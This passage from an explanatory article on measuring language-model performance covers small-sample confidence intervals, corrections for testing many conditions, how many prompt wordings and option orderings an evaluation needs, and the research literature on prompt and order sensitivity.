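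Greedy decoding would make these contests look more reliable by removing the variation between seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that Oat-Zero's and LIMO's developers each evaluated their model on AIME 2024 with a single run at temperature zero. They also list 64 runs at temperature zero for s1.1, which would all be identical under truly greedy decoding.

### Intervals for small samples

The usual formula for a confidence interval also fails on small tests. If a model answers all 30 questions correctly, its scores have a standard deviation of zero, so the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it answers 27 correctly, the interval runs from 79% to 101%.

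Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies using the bell curve for averages of large samples. The usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the data, also fell short of 95%.

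They recommend the Wilson interval for a single model. For an observed accuracy $\hat{a}$ on $n$ items, with $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat{a}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The formula pulls the centre of the interval towards 50% and never goes below 0% or above 100%.

| Correct answers | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
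| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |
| 27 of 30 | 79% to 101% | 74% to 97% |
| 70 of 100 | 61% to 79% | 60% to 78% |

A Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand performs about as well. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian methods for paired comparisons and for grouped questions, where they found that clustered standard errors were too small on small tests. McNemar's exact test avoids this problem because it does not rely on a normal approximation, but it gives only a p-value, and readers also need an interval for the size of the gain.

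For the geography researcher's score of 70 out of 100, the two intervals are almost the same. The choice of formula matters most with fewer than about 100 items and for scores near 0% or 100%, which are common in tests for rare behaviours. If none of 30 prompts produces a harmful reply, the Wilson interval for the rate of harmful replies to prompts of that kind still extends to 11%.

### Testing many conditions

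Researchers usually test more than one extra sentence. Suppose the geography researcher tries 20 sentences, none of which has any effect. If the 20 tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one gave a p-value below 0.05. If she reported only the best sentence, readers could not tell that she had tried 19 others.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 sentences, each p-value must be below 0.0025, and the chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, even though the tests share the same questions. The correction reduces power. The 1.96 in the sample-size formula rises to 3.02, so detecting a 3-point difference when 10% of items flip takes about 1,660 items instead of 870. A McNemar test needs at least ten disagreements to reach the new threshold, and if there are only ten, all must be in the same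 direction.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and loses less power. The researcher sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Alternatively, she can try the 20 sentences on one set of items, pick the best, and test only that one on new items at the 0.05 threshold.

A similar problem arises when one change is tested on several benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues use three methods to combine the results:

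- The pooled test adds up the flips from all benchmarks, which works best when a decline is widespread.
- The max-drop test takes the largest standardised drop and simulates how large the biggest drop would be by chance. It is best at finding a decline on a single benchmark.
- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values and falls between the other two.

One version of Llama-3.1 8B with 8-bit parameters had a pooled p-value of 0.21 but a max-drop p-value of 0.014, which suggests that it did worse on one benchmark and that pooling the benchmarks diluted the decline.

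They flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This rule could raise the false positive rate to as much as 15% by the Bonferroni argument, although the actual rate was usually lower in their simulations. They also tested four compressed versions of the 70B model. Correcting for those four tests alone lowers the threshold to 0.0125. The 0.61-point drop easily meets this threshold, but the 0.3-point drop, with a p-value of 0.025, does not.

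## How many prompt wordings and formats are needed

In the counting study, the choice of wording changed GPT-4's accuracy by 28 points at one list length. Adding items does not reduce the uncertainty from this choice, so a researcher who wants a conclusion about a task that holds across wordings needs to sample templates as well as items.

### Items crossed with templates

Suppose she puts each of $n$ items into each of $m$ templates and runs every prompt once with greedy decoding. If the items and templates are random draws from their populations, the average of all $nm$ scores has the variance

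$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{IT}^2}{nm}$$

The template variance $\sigma_T^2$ is large when some templates produce higher average scores than others. All scores from a template share its advantage, so only more templates reduce this term. The item variance $\sigma_I^2$ comes from differences in question difficulty, and only more items reduce it. The interaction variance $\sigma_{IT}^2$ comes from particular combinations of template and item. For example, a template that requires a one-word reply might help with the question about Quito and hurt on a question about a disputed border. Each prompt is a new combination, so this term shrinks as the total number of prompts grows. The interaction term also includes any leftover run-to-run variance.

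The formula belongs to generalizability theory, which psychologists use to plan tests with several raters and tasks. Kishore (2026) applies the theory in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* to language models that rate learners' English. Messing applies it to benchmarks in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.

In a hypothetical experiment, the standard deviations are 3 points for templates, 40 for items and 25 for the interaction between them. These values would fit a right-or-wrong test on which the model averages about 66% and changes its score on about 13% of items when the template changes. The researcher can make at most 1,000 calls.

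| Design | Template term | Item term | Interaction term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 template, 1,000 items | 9.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 3.35 points |
| 10 templates, the same 100 items in each | 0.9 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 4.19 points |
| 10 templates dealt out among 1,000 items | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.77 points |

In the last design, each item appears in only one template, and each template gets 100 different items. This takes no more model calls than using a single template and nearly halves the standard error. Crossing every item with every template wastes calls on repeated items when new ones are available. If only 100 items exist, crossing is worthwhile, because one template on those items would have a standard error of 5.6 points.

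With a single template, the researcher would also not notice the problem, because the usual formula uses only the variation between items. Her standard error would be 1.5 points instead of 3.35, and her 95% interval would contain the average over all templates about 62% of the time. With 10,000 items, the interval would be narrower and contain that average only 24% of the time. Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies. Intervals based on one judge model and one prompt wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time.

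In the dealt-out design, the researcher calculates the correct standard error by averaging the scores within each template, then dividing the standard deviation of the ten averages by $\sqrt{10}$. With only ten averages, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96.

This design cannot separate item variance from interaction variance, because no item appears twice, and it is poor at ranking templates. Even if all ten templates were tested on the same 100 items and were equally good, the interaction alone would put the best of them about 4 points above the average. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt often changes from one evaluation to the next, especially on small budgets. A researcher who tries ten wordings and reports the highest score therefore overstates how well the model performs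 with that wording.

She can run a small crossed pilot to estimate the three variances, then use the formula to choose the design. Messing tried this on MMLU with a pilot of 30 questions. In the projections, it was best to add questions first, then add wordings once all 200 questions were in use. With larger budgets, this plan had roughly half the error of a design that kept to one wording. A design that ran each prompt three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the planned one.

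However, the template variance is hard to estimate from only a few templates. If four templates have averages with a standard deviation of 3 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 11 points. With ten templates, the range is 2.1 to 5.5. Both ranges assume that template averages are normally distributed and that there are enough items to measure each average exactly. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings for this reason.

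Once the template variance is known, the first term gives the number of templates needed. Keeping the error from wording at 1 point takes one template if the standard deviation across templates is 1 point, nine if it is 3 points, and a hundred if it is 10 points.

### Comparing two conditions

When the researcher runs both conditions in every template, a template that raises all scores raises both averages, and its advantage cancels in the difference. The formula keeps its form, but each variance now describes the effect of the condition instead of the score:

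$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\tau_T^2}{m} + \frac{\tau_I^2}{n} + \frac{\tau_{IT}^2}{nm}$$

Here $\tau_T$ measures how much the average gain from "Check your answer before replying" differs between templates, $\tau_I$ measures how much it differs between items, and $\tau_{IT}$ measures the remaining variation in the gain. If the average gain were the same in every template, $\tau_T$ would be zero and one template would be enough, even if templates differed greatly in difficulty.

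As an invented example, suppose these standard deviations are 2, 20 and 40 points, which matches the 20% flip probability in the geography experiment, and the researcher can afford 1,000 pairs of calls. Using one template on 1,000 items gives a standard error of 2.4 points for the gain, and so does using ten templates on the same 100 items. Splitting 1,000 items among ten templates, with one template per item, gives 1.5 points. Reusing items loses less precision here than it did for a single score, because most of the difference between easy and hard questions cancels out of the gain.

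The cancellation depends on running both members of a pair in the same template. If she ran the plain condition in one template and the extra sentence in another, the difference between the templates would become part of the apparent gain. With a template standard deviation of 3 points, that alone would add an error of 4.2 points, which adding items would not reduce.

She can also count the templates in which the sentence helped. To claim that the effect holds across wordings at the 0.05 threshold, she needs at least six templates, by the same arithmetic as McNemar's test. With only six, the effect must have the same direction in all of them. A mixed model with a random slope for condition also uses the sizes of the gains, and Lin advises simplifying it only if it fails to converge.

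### How ReliableEval chooses the number of prompts

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, offer a recipe for a whole benchmark. They call each run of the benchmark under randomly drawn prompt settings a resampling. By their definition, $n$ resamplings give a reliable evaluation if

$$P\big(|\mu_S - \mu| > \epsilon\big) < \delta$$

where $\mu_S$ is the model's average score over the $n$ resamplings and $\mu$ is its average over every variation that preserves the meaning. The same must hold for the variance of the scores. They suggest a margin $\epsilon$ of 0.01, or 1 percentage point, and a $\delta$ of 0.1, so that the sample is within the margin at least 90% of the time.

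The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the margin and the confidence level.
2. List what may vary without changing the meaning. For multiple-choice tests, Lior and colleagues varied the instruction's wording, the order of the options, their labels (such as letters or Roman numerals) and the separators between them.
3. Run one fairly cheap reference model on 100 resamplings and treat its average as the truth. Then take subsets of each size, measure how far their averages fall from that truth, and find the smallest size at which the 95th percentile of the deviations is within the margin.
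4. Draw that many resamplings, run every model on them, and report the distribution of scores.

The third step is slightly stricter than the definition, since it lets only 5% of subsets miss the margin instead of 10%.

Lior and colleagues applied this to five leading models of early 2025 and three benchmarks. The number of resamplings needed depended on both the model and the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many as the much stronger Llama-3.3-70B, so a small model can give a safe estimate for a larger one. The models' score distributions often overlapped, so someone could pick a prompt to support almost any ranking of them.

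For the average score, the required number follows almost entirely from the standard deviation across resamplings. The bell curve gives these approximate values for a 1-point margin:

| Standard deviation across resamplings | Needed according to a 100-resampling pilot | Needed if the possible prompts are unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | 4 |
| 2 points | 14 | 16 |
| 3 points | 26 | 35 |
| 5 points | 50 | 97 |

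The pilot gives lower numbers because it compares each subset with the same 100 resamplings the subset was drawn from. A subset of all 100 would have no error, so the procedure can never give a number above 100. The condition on the variance adds little, because a standard deviation of 3 percentage points is a variance of 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the margin of 0.01.

For GPQA-Diamond, the 1-point margin also excludes error from the choice of questions, because Lior and colleagues used all 198 questions in every resampling. Enough resamplings will determine the average for those questions, but the choice of questions still leaves a standard error of about 3.5 points for a model scoring near 50% or 60%. For SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, they drew 1,000 new questions each time, so the spread of its results includes item variance.

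They left open how benchmark size affects the number of resamplings needed, which can be calculated from the crossed formula. On a fixed set of $n$ items, template averages vary with variance $\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_{IT}^2/n$. With invented values of 3 points for $\sigma_T$ and 25 points for $\sigma_{IT}$, a 1-point margin requires about 35 templates for 5,700 items and 47 for 198. Small benchmarks need more wordings because the interaction between items and templates is averaged over fewer items.

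Cost is another limit. Lior and colleagues spent $420 on the reference model and between $60 and $100 on each of the other four.

### How PromptEval fills in missing scores

Testing 100 templates on a whole benchmark would normally cost 100 times as much as testing one. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which runs a small share of the prompts and predicts the rest. It borrows a model from educational testing, where students have abilities and questions have difficulties. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a right answer to item $i$ in template $t$ is

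$$P(s_{it} = 1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta_t - \beta_i))}$$

Here $\theta_t$ describes how well the template works and $\beta_i$ how hard the item is.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a researcher has 100 templates, which makes 100,000 possible prompts. She can make only 2,000 calls, as many as two ordinary evaluations require. PromptEval spreads the calls evenly, so each template is used with 20 items and each item appears in two templates. It then fits its model to the 2,000 scores by logistic regression, which takes seconds on a laptop. For each template, it keeps the 20 observed scores, fills in the other 980 with predicted probabilities, and averages all 1,000. If the language model answers 14 of a template's 20 items correctly, the template's estimate is lower if those items were easy than if they were hard.

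Twenty answers are too few to judge a template on its own, so PromptEval can also use features of the templates, such as embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), so that results from one template improve the estimates for similar ones. Using only as many answers as two ordinary evaluations, Polo and colleagues could accurately estimate performance quantiles across 100 templates on MMLU.

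The Rasch model assumes that a template which is better for one item is better for all of them, so it cannot represent a wording that helps on one question and hurts on another. Such interactions partly average out in a template's overall score, but PromptEval is not suited to predicting which items will flip when the template changes. PromptEval is useful for estimating how much templates differ. A researcher who wants only the overall average does not need it, because the plain mean of an evenly spread sample, as in the dealt-out design, already estimates that average.

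### The dispute over template variance

Researchers disagree about how much templates differ. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) conclude that crude scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity. Many evaluations of multiple-choice questions compare the probabilities of the answer options instead of reading the model's reply. Others look for an exact phrase or count the words the reply shares with a reference answer. Counting shared words gives "Fifty years" half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". A template that leads the model to phrase its answer differently can therefore lower the score without making the answer worse.

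They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates and greedy decoding. They scored the replies both in the traditional way and with another model, which saw the reference answer and judged whether the reply matched it. For every pair of templates, they calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if both templates put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table compares the two scoring methods on the same four models, except for MATH, where it includes all seven.

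| Benchmark | Traditional scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under traditional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates. It probably should be 1.7.) On MATH, the judge made no difference because the existing scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions.

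This is strong evidence that bad scoring can be mistaken for template variance, though ARC-Challenge is the most favourable case. On GPQA-Diamond the correlation reached only 0.50. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so it also depends on how close the models' scores are.

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had students mark one model's answers to 50 questions in all 12 templates. The model was right in every template or wrong in every template on 73% of the questions, which they take as a sign of stability. The score on the other 27% changed at least once, and on GPQA-Diamond that share was 48%. The averages stayed stable because gains and losses cancelled, which in the crossed formula means that template variance was small but interaction variance was not.

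This distinction explains much of the disagreement with *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). *Brittlebench* changed the questions of eight benchmarks in ways meant to preserve their meaning, including paraphrases, typos, added personas and stray quotation marks. These changes accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models' scores, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But this measure adds template variance to interaction variance. In the invented example, that sum is 28% of the total variance, while template variance alone is 0.4%.

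Hua and colleagues' data give similar figures when measured the same way. They report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement. For right-or-wrong scores, one minus kappa is the share of variance that lies within questions, and it ranges from 21% to 33% across their six benchmarks. Although one paper calls the models robust and the other calls them brittle, individual answers depend on the wording about equally often in both, at least for the commercial models.

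Some of the disagreement is real, because Romanou and colleagues also found shifts in average scores. For each kind of change they took the version that lowered accuracy most and averaged the drop over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Worst typo or spacing change | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 5.7 points |
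| Qwen-32b | 7.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Llama3.3-70b | 7.5 points | 0.9 points |

Picking the worst version exaggerates the typical drop, and some of the drops could still come from scoring. Even so, paraphrases reduced most models' performance only a little, while damaged text reduced it for all of them. Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, which includes cases where only two models with nearly equal scores switched places.

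On MMLU, Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings, which suggests a standard deviation of around 0.7 points. When a judge graded the answers, Hua and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.5 to 2 points for seven models on ARC-Challenge. So 1 or 2 points is a reasonable first guess for competently worded questions with definite answers. If the standard deviation is 1 point, splitting 1,000 items among ten templates instead of using one lowers the standard error only from 1.8 to 1.5 points, but it is still worth doing because it requires no extra calls. Older models may be more sensitive to wording. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports that rewording medical questions changed some answers in a study of models such as GPT-3.5.

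Tasks without a definite answer can give much larger figures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 sampled replies to each. Prompts accounted for 36.4% of the variance in originality, nearly as much as the choice of model (40.9%), but for only 4.2% of the variance in the number of ideas. The large effect on originality came from some of the five prompts that used different strategies, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. Four other prompts made only minor changes, including a rewording and added typos, and their originality scores were about the same as the baseline's.

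A judge model has its own prompt, and its judgements can also be sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two models which of two replies was better, using two equivalent judging prompts. One judge preferred the same reply under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and the other on 7 of 10. Ten questions are very few, and choosing the better reply is harder than checking an answer against a reference. Hua and colleagues' judge agreed closely with their human markers overall, though less well on NarrativeQA, and a second judge gave almost the same results on ARC-Challenge. Their remedy is therefore convincing for closed questions. For judgements of quality or tone, the researcher should vary the judge's prompt as well.

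### Which wordings belong in the population

Much of the dispute is about which wordings to count. Messing tried a fifth wording on MMLU that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, but the software cut off many of the replies, and he excluded that wording. If he had kept it and marked those replies wrong, the prompt's share of the variance in the estimated average would have risen from 2.7% to 70%, reversing the conclusion about whether wording matters.

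His rule is that all variants must keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Kishore agrees that a paraphrase which adds a criterion is "a different instrument, not a different prompt", but lists output format among the features researchers should vary. Hua and colleagues also let the answer format vary. Whether to vary it depends on the conclusion researchers want to draw. If other laboratories will use the benchmark in their own formats, the population should include those formats. If a company will always use one format, including others adds irrelevant variance.

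*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) attributes a significant part of prompt sensitivity to prompts that do not fully specify the task. Prompts with proper instructions had higher scores and lower variance than minimal ones. Including vague prompts therefore partly measures how well the model infers the intended task, which is fair for conclusions about hurried users but misleading for conclusions about the model's knowledge.

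Paraphrases written by a language model reflect that model's style. Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o to write theirs, as did Romanou and colleagues, who suggest that such paraphrases may standardise the language and so make questions easier. That could be one reason the paraphrases harmed performance so little. Ten paraphrases of one sentence also tend to share its structure, so they may provide less information than ten independent wordings. Kishore warns that near-identical paraphrases hide the error the researcher is trying to measure. A sample of real requests would represent users better, and asking several colleagues to write a prompt from the same description would show how much researchers' wordings differ.

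Researchers must then decide whether two wordings mean the same thing. Romanou and colleagues required that the correct answer stay the same and that the prompt still contain everything needed to find it. A judge model checked 100 examples of each kind of change on each benchmark, and three experts checked some of the riskier kinds. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. This test does not work for questions about attitudes, which have no correct answer to compare. For example, a person could reasonably answer "no" to both "Is it acceptable to lie to a friend?" and "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?", even though they may look like opposite forms of one question.

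For such questions, people have to judge whether the wordings are equivalent. Kishore recommends that two experts confirm this before any data collection. The timing is important because a researcher who has seen the scores can always find a reason why the most inconvenient wording meant something else. The model's own answers can't be used to judge equivalence, because if a different answer counted as proof of a different meaning, every model would be consistent by definition. If the researcher publishes the rejected wordings, her reasons for rejecting them, and their scores if she ran them, readers who disagree with her choices can recalculate the result.

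## How many orderings of options and examples are needed

A researcher can list every ordering of a question's parts, but not every way to word it. Two answer options have 2 orderings, four have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, and five have 120. Researchers rarely need experts to confirm that two orderings mean the same thing, unless an option such as "none of the above" has to stay last. But the lists soon become too long to test in full, since eight worked examples have 40,320 orderings and ten options have 3,628,800.

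### How a preference for option A distorts a score

Suppose the geography researcher rewrites her 100 questions with four options each, and the model knows 40 of the answers and picks option A on the other 60 questions. The model scores 100% if she always puts the correct answer first and 40% if she never does. She can avoid both errors by showing every question in four rotations, so that each option appears once in each position. The model then gets each of the 60 unknown questions right in one rotation out of four, so its average score is 40% + 15% = 55%. A model that knew 40 answers and guessed the rest at random would average the same.

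A model's preference for one answer letter can look like an opinion. Suppose a researcher asks what a city should do first about traffic, and offers new roads, more buses, cycle lanes or tolls, in that order. A model that always answers A appears to favor new roads, but if the order is reversed it appears to favor tolls. Over four rotations it picks each policy once, which correctly suggests that it has no preference among them.

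Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, report an example from Phi-3-mini, a small open model. They asked it which type of energy a radiator gives off, and it answered A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when "heat" came first. In the other three, "heat" still had 32% to 44% of the probability, but the answers were wrong because only the most probable letter was picked.

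### Why rotation does not cancel every effect

Rotation cancels a pure position effect because each option appears in each position once. But it keeps most neighbours together, so it does not cancel an effect that depends on which options are adjacent. In another invented example, a researcher asks which of four capitals is closest to the equator: Bogotá (B), Quito (Q), Lima (L) or Caracas (C). The model correctly picks Quito unless Bogotá is listed directly before it.

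| Design | Orderings | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations of one ordering | BQLC, QLCB, LCBQ, CBQL | 1 of 4 |
| Rotations of another ordering | QBLC, BLCQ, LCQB, CQBL | 4 of 4 |
| Balanced Latin square | BQCL, QLBC, LCQB, CBLQ | 3 of 4 |
| Full enumeration | all 24 | 18 of 24 |

A Latin square is a set of orderings in which each option takes each position exactly once, so a set of rotations is one kind of Latin square. In a balanced Latin square, each option also comes directly before every other option exactly once. Here, four calls using a balanced Latin square give the same 75% as full enumeration. Balancing an odd number of options this way usually requires two squares.

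### What each design costs

| Design | Calls for 100 four-option items | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed ordering | 100 | A position preference can bias the score |
| Random ordering for each item | 100 | A position preference adds noise |
| All rotations | 400 | Neighbour effects |
| Balanced Latin square | 400 | Effects of more complex arrangements |
| Full enumeration | 2,400 | No error from order |

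The researcher can improve on random assignment, without running the model more times, by putting the correct answer in each of the four positions on exactly 25 of the 100 items.

Replies to different orderings of the same item are repeated measurements of that item, because they all share its difficulty. As with repeat runs, the researcher should average them for each item first. The 2,400 replies from testing all 24 orderings for each of 100 items then count as 100 observations about geography questions.

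Averaging scores is also safer than combining the orderings into one final answer. Ok and colleagues multiplied each option's probability under one ordering by its probability under the reverse ordering. This removed about a third of the cases in which the answer depended on the order, but about two in five of the questions it stabilized ended up with a wrong answer.

Full enumeration leaves no sampling error from order because it measures the entire population of orderings. If she instead draws $m$ of the $M$ possible orderings at random, without repeats, the order contributes this variance to an item's average:

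$$\frac{\sigma_O^2}{m}\times\frac{M-m}{M-1}$$

Here $\sigma_O^2$ is the variance of the item's score over all $M$ orderings. The second fraction is zero when $m = M$. It is 0.87 with 4 of 24 orderings and practically 1 with a few of the 40,320 orderings of eight examples, so testing a few of those is like sampling from an unlimited population.

Some options have a natural order, such as those on a scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Shuffling them would create a scale that ordinary surveys don't use, so the population of sensible orderings may contain only the original and its reverse. *Stance Drift* (2026) tested both on survey questions, and its summary score changed only from 0.570 to 0.584.

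### The founding experiments

Research on order effects in language models began with worked examples. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 four reviews labelled positive or negative, in all 24 possible orders, followed by a new review to classify. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing. Most of the bad orders made the model choose one label far too often.

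There was also no order that worked well across models and that other researchers could adopt. One order scored 88.7% with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next smaller version. The rank correlation of the 24 scores between the largest GPT-3 and a much smaller one was 0.05.

For answer options, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models, using the most probable option letter or, for GPT-3.5, a temperature of zero. They moved every correct answer on MMLU to the same position:

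| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

With every correct answer at A, Llama-30B beat GPT-3.5 by 3 points, and with every correct answer at D it trailed by 20.

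Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models favoured a position or the letter attached to it. When they removed the letters from GPT-3.5's prompts, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 5.5 to 1.0 points. Shuffling the letters, so that "B" might label the first option, left it at 5.1. GPT-3.5 therefore mainly favoured certain letters, although some other models still had a clear position preference when the letters were removed. Rotating the answers through the positions cancels both preferences because each letter stays with its position.

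Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reported gaps of about 13 to 75 points between the best and worst orderings for GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT on five tests. They used the known answers to pick these orderings separately for each question, so the gap is the share of questions on which some ordering changed the score. An ordinary reshuffling of the whole test would change its average far less.

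Their results also suggest that rotation can miss real effects. The models were most sensitive to order when their top two options were first and last, and least sensitive when the two were neighbours. On a commonsense test, keeping GPT-4's top two options side by side and reordering the rest produced only 23% of the original gap. Rotation does not vary this distance evenly, since two options that start two places apart in a list of four stay two places apart in every rotation.

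When a survey uses a single ordering, the order and labels of the options can account for most of a language model's answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 US census questions to 43 models and recorded the probability of each answer. It used every ordering for questions with up to six answers, at most 5,000 for longer ones, and at most 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. All the models showed a substantial bias involving the letter A. After averaging over orderings, the base models (those without instruction training) gave nearly equal probability to every answer, whatever the question.

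### Whether the effect has shrunk

The effect of option order has become small for the strongest models, at least on questions they find easy. Ok and colleagues asked three recent OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions in four rotations, and repeated one rotation to measure run-to-run variation. They counted how often the chosen option differed between two calls:

| Model | Same ordering | Different orderings |
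|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only for GPT-6 Luna did reordering clearly change more answers than asking again.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) compared the original order with one shuffled order on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% and 98.7%, and only five of its answers changed between right and wrong. Across the six larger models, 0.5% to 6.2% of answers changed in this way. For two small models, 25% to 30% did, with gains and losses nearly equal. Much of the change in the small models was probably run-to-run variance, since they gave the same answer in all five attempts on fewer than half of the questions.

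Smaller open models remain sensitive to option order even when the scoring is deterministic. Ok and colleagues ran eight of them through all 24 orderings on four tests. On average, the answer changed at least once on 37.7% of questions over the four rotations and on 47.2% over all 24 orderings. For about one in ten questions with a stable answer under rotation, the answer changed under another balanced set of four orderings. Rotation therefore cannot establish that a particular answer is independent of order.

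Across 41 open models and 12 tests, the share of questions whose answers depended on order fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). Answers changed mostly when the two most probable options had similar probabilities. This suggests that order effects have shrunk because models have become more accurate. The effects may still matter on questions that are hard for the model and on opinion questions.

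As with wordings, average scores can hide changes in individual answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) ran a social-bias test in all three rotations of its options. On 7.8% of items, the model switched between giving an answer and choosing "unknown" depending on the rotation, but a single fixed rotation misstated the overall rate of "unknown" by 0.21 points. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) moved the correct answer through all four positions on 400 legal questions, and the resulting averages were within 2.2 points of the single-order scores.

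The evidence of improvement is weaker for worked examples. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten random orders each, mostly on open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Changing the order gave an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, and changing the examples themselves gave 2.3. These figures can't be compared directly with the differences of 35 points or more that Lu and colleagues saw between the best and worst orders, because a range is always wider than a standard deviation.

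On AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic, Li and colleagues' models had an average standard deviation of 2.7 points across orderings. In 2021, Lu and colleagues reported 7.3 points for the largest GPT-2 and 1.7 for the largest GPT-3. The studies used different numbers of examples, but the figures suggest that a model's size matters at least as much as its age. GPT-5 nano, the only commercial model in the newer study, had a standard deviation of 2.3 points over several tests. Some of that may be run-to-run variance, because the model accepts only its default temperature.

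### Choosing the number from a pilot

For answer options, the researcher can take about 50 items and run each in all 24 orderings, which costs 1,200 calls. With more than four options, she can use ten or so random orderings per item instead. She then calculates $\sigma_I^2$, the variance between the items' averages, and $\sigma_O^2$, the average variance between orderings of the same item. If the main experiment has $n$ items and gives each one its own random draw of $m$ orderings, the standard error is given by

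$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_O^2}{nm}\times\frac{M-m}{M-1}$$

A reasonable rule is to use the smallest $m$ that makes the order term at most a tenth of the item term. The standard error is then no more than 5% larger than with full enumeration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pilot gives $\sigma_I^2 = 0.15$ and $\sigma_O^2 = 0.06$, and that she has 100 items:

| Orderings per item | Calls | Standard error for questions of this kind | Standard error for these 100 questions only |
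|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.6 points | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 200 | 4.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 4 | 400 | 4.0 points | 1.1 points |
| 24 | 2,400 | 3.9 points | 0 |

The rule gives four orderings, and a balanced Latin square is a good way to choose them. But if she can write more questions, using 400 with one random ordering each gives a standard error of 2.3 points for the same 400 calls. Running every ordering is worth the extra calls mainly when the conclusion concerns these exact questions or the stability of individual answers. In a paired comparison, she should use the same orderings for both conditions and calculate the variances from the score differences.

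If the model's replies vary between runs, the pilot should also run one ordering more than once. If reordering changes answers no more often than rerunning the same ordering does, one random ordering per item is enough.

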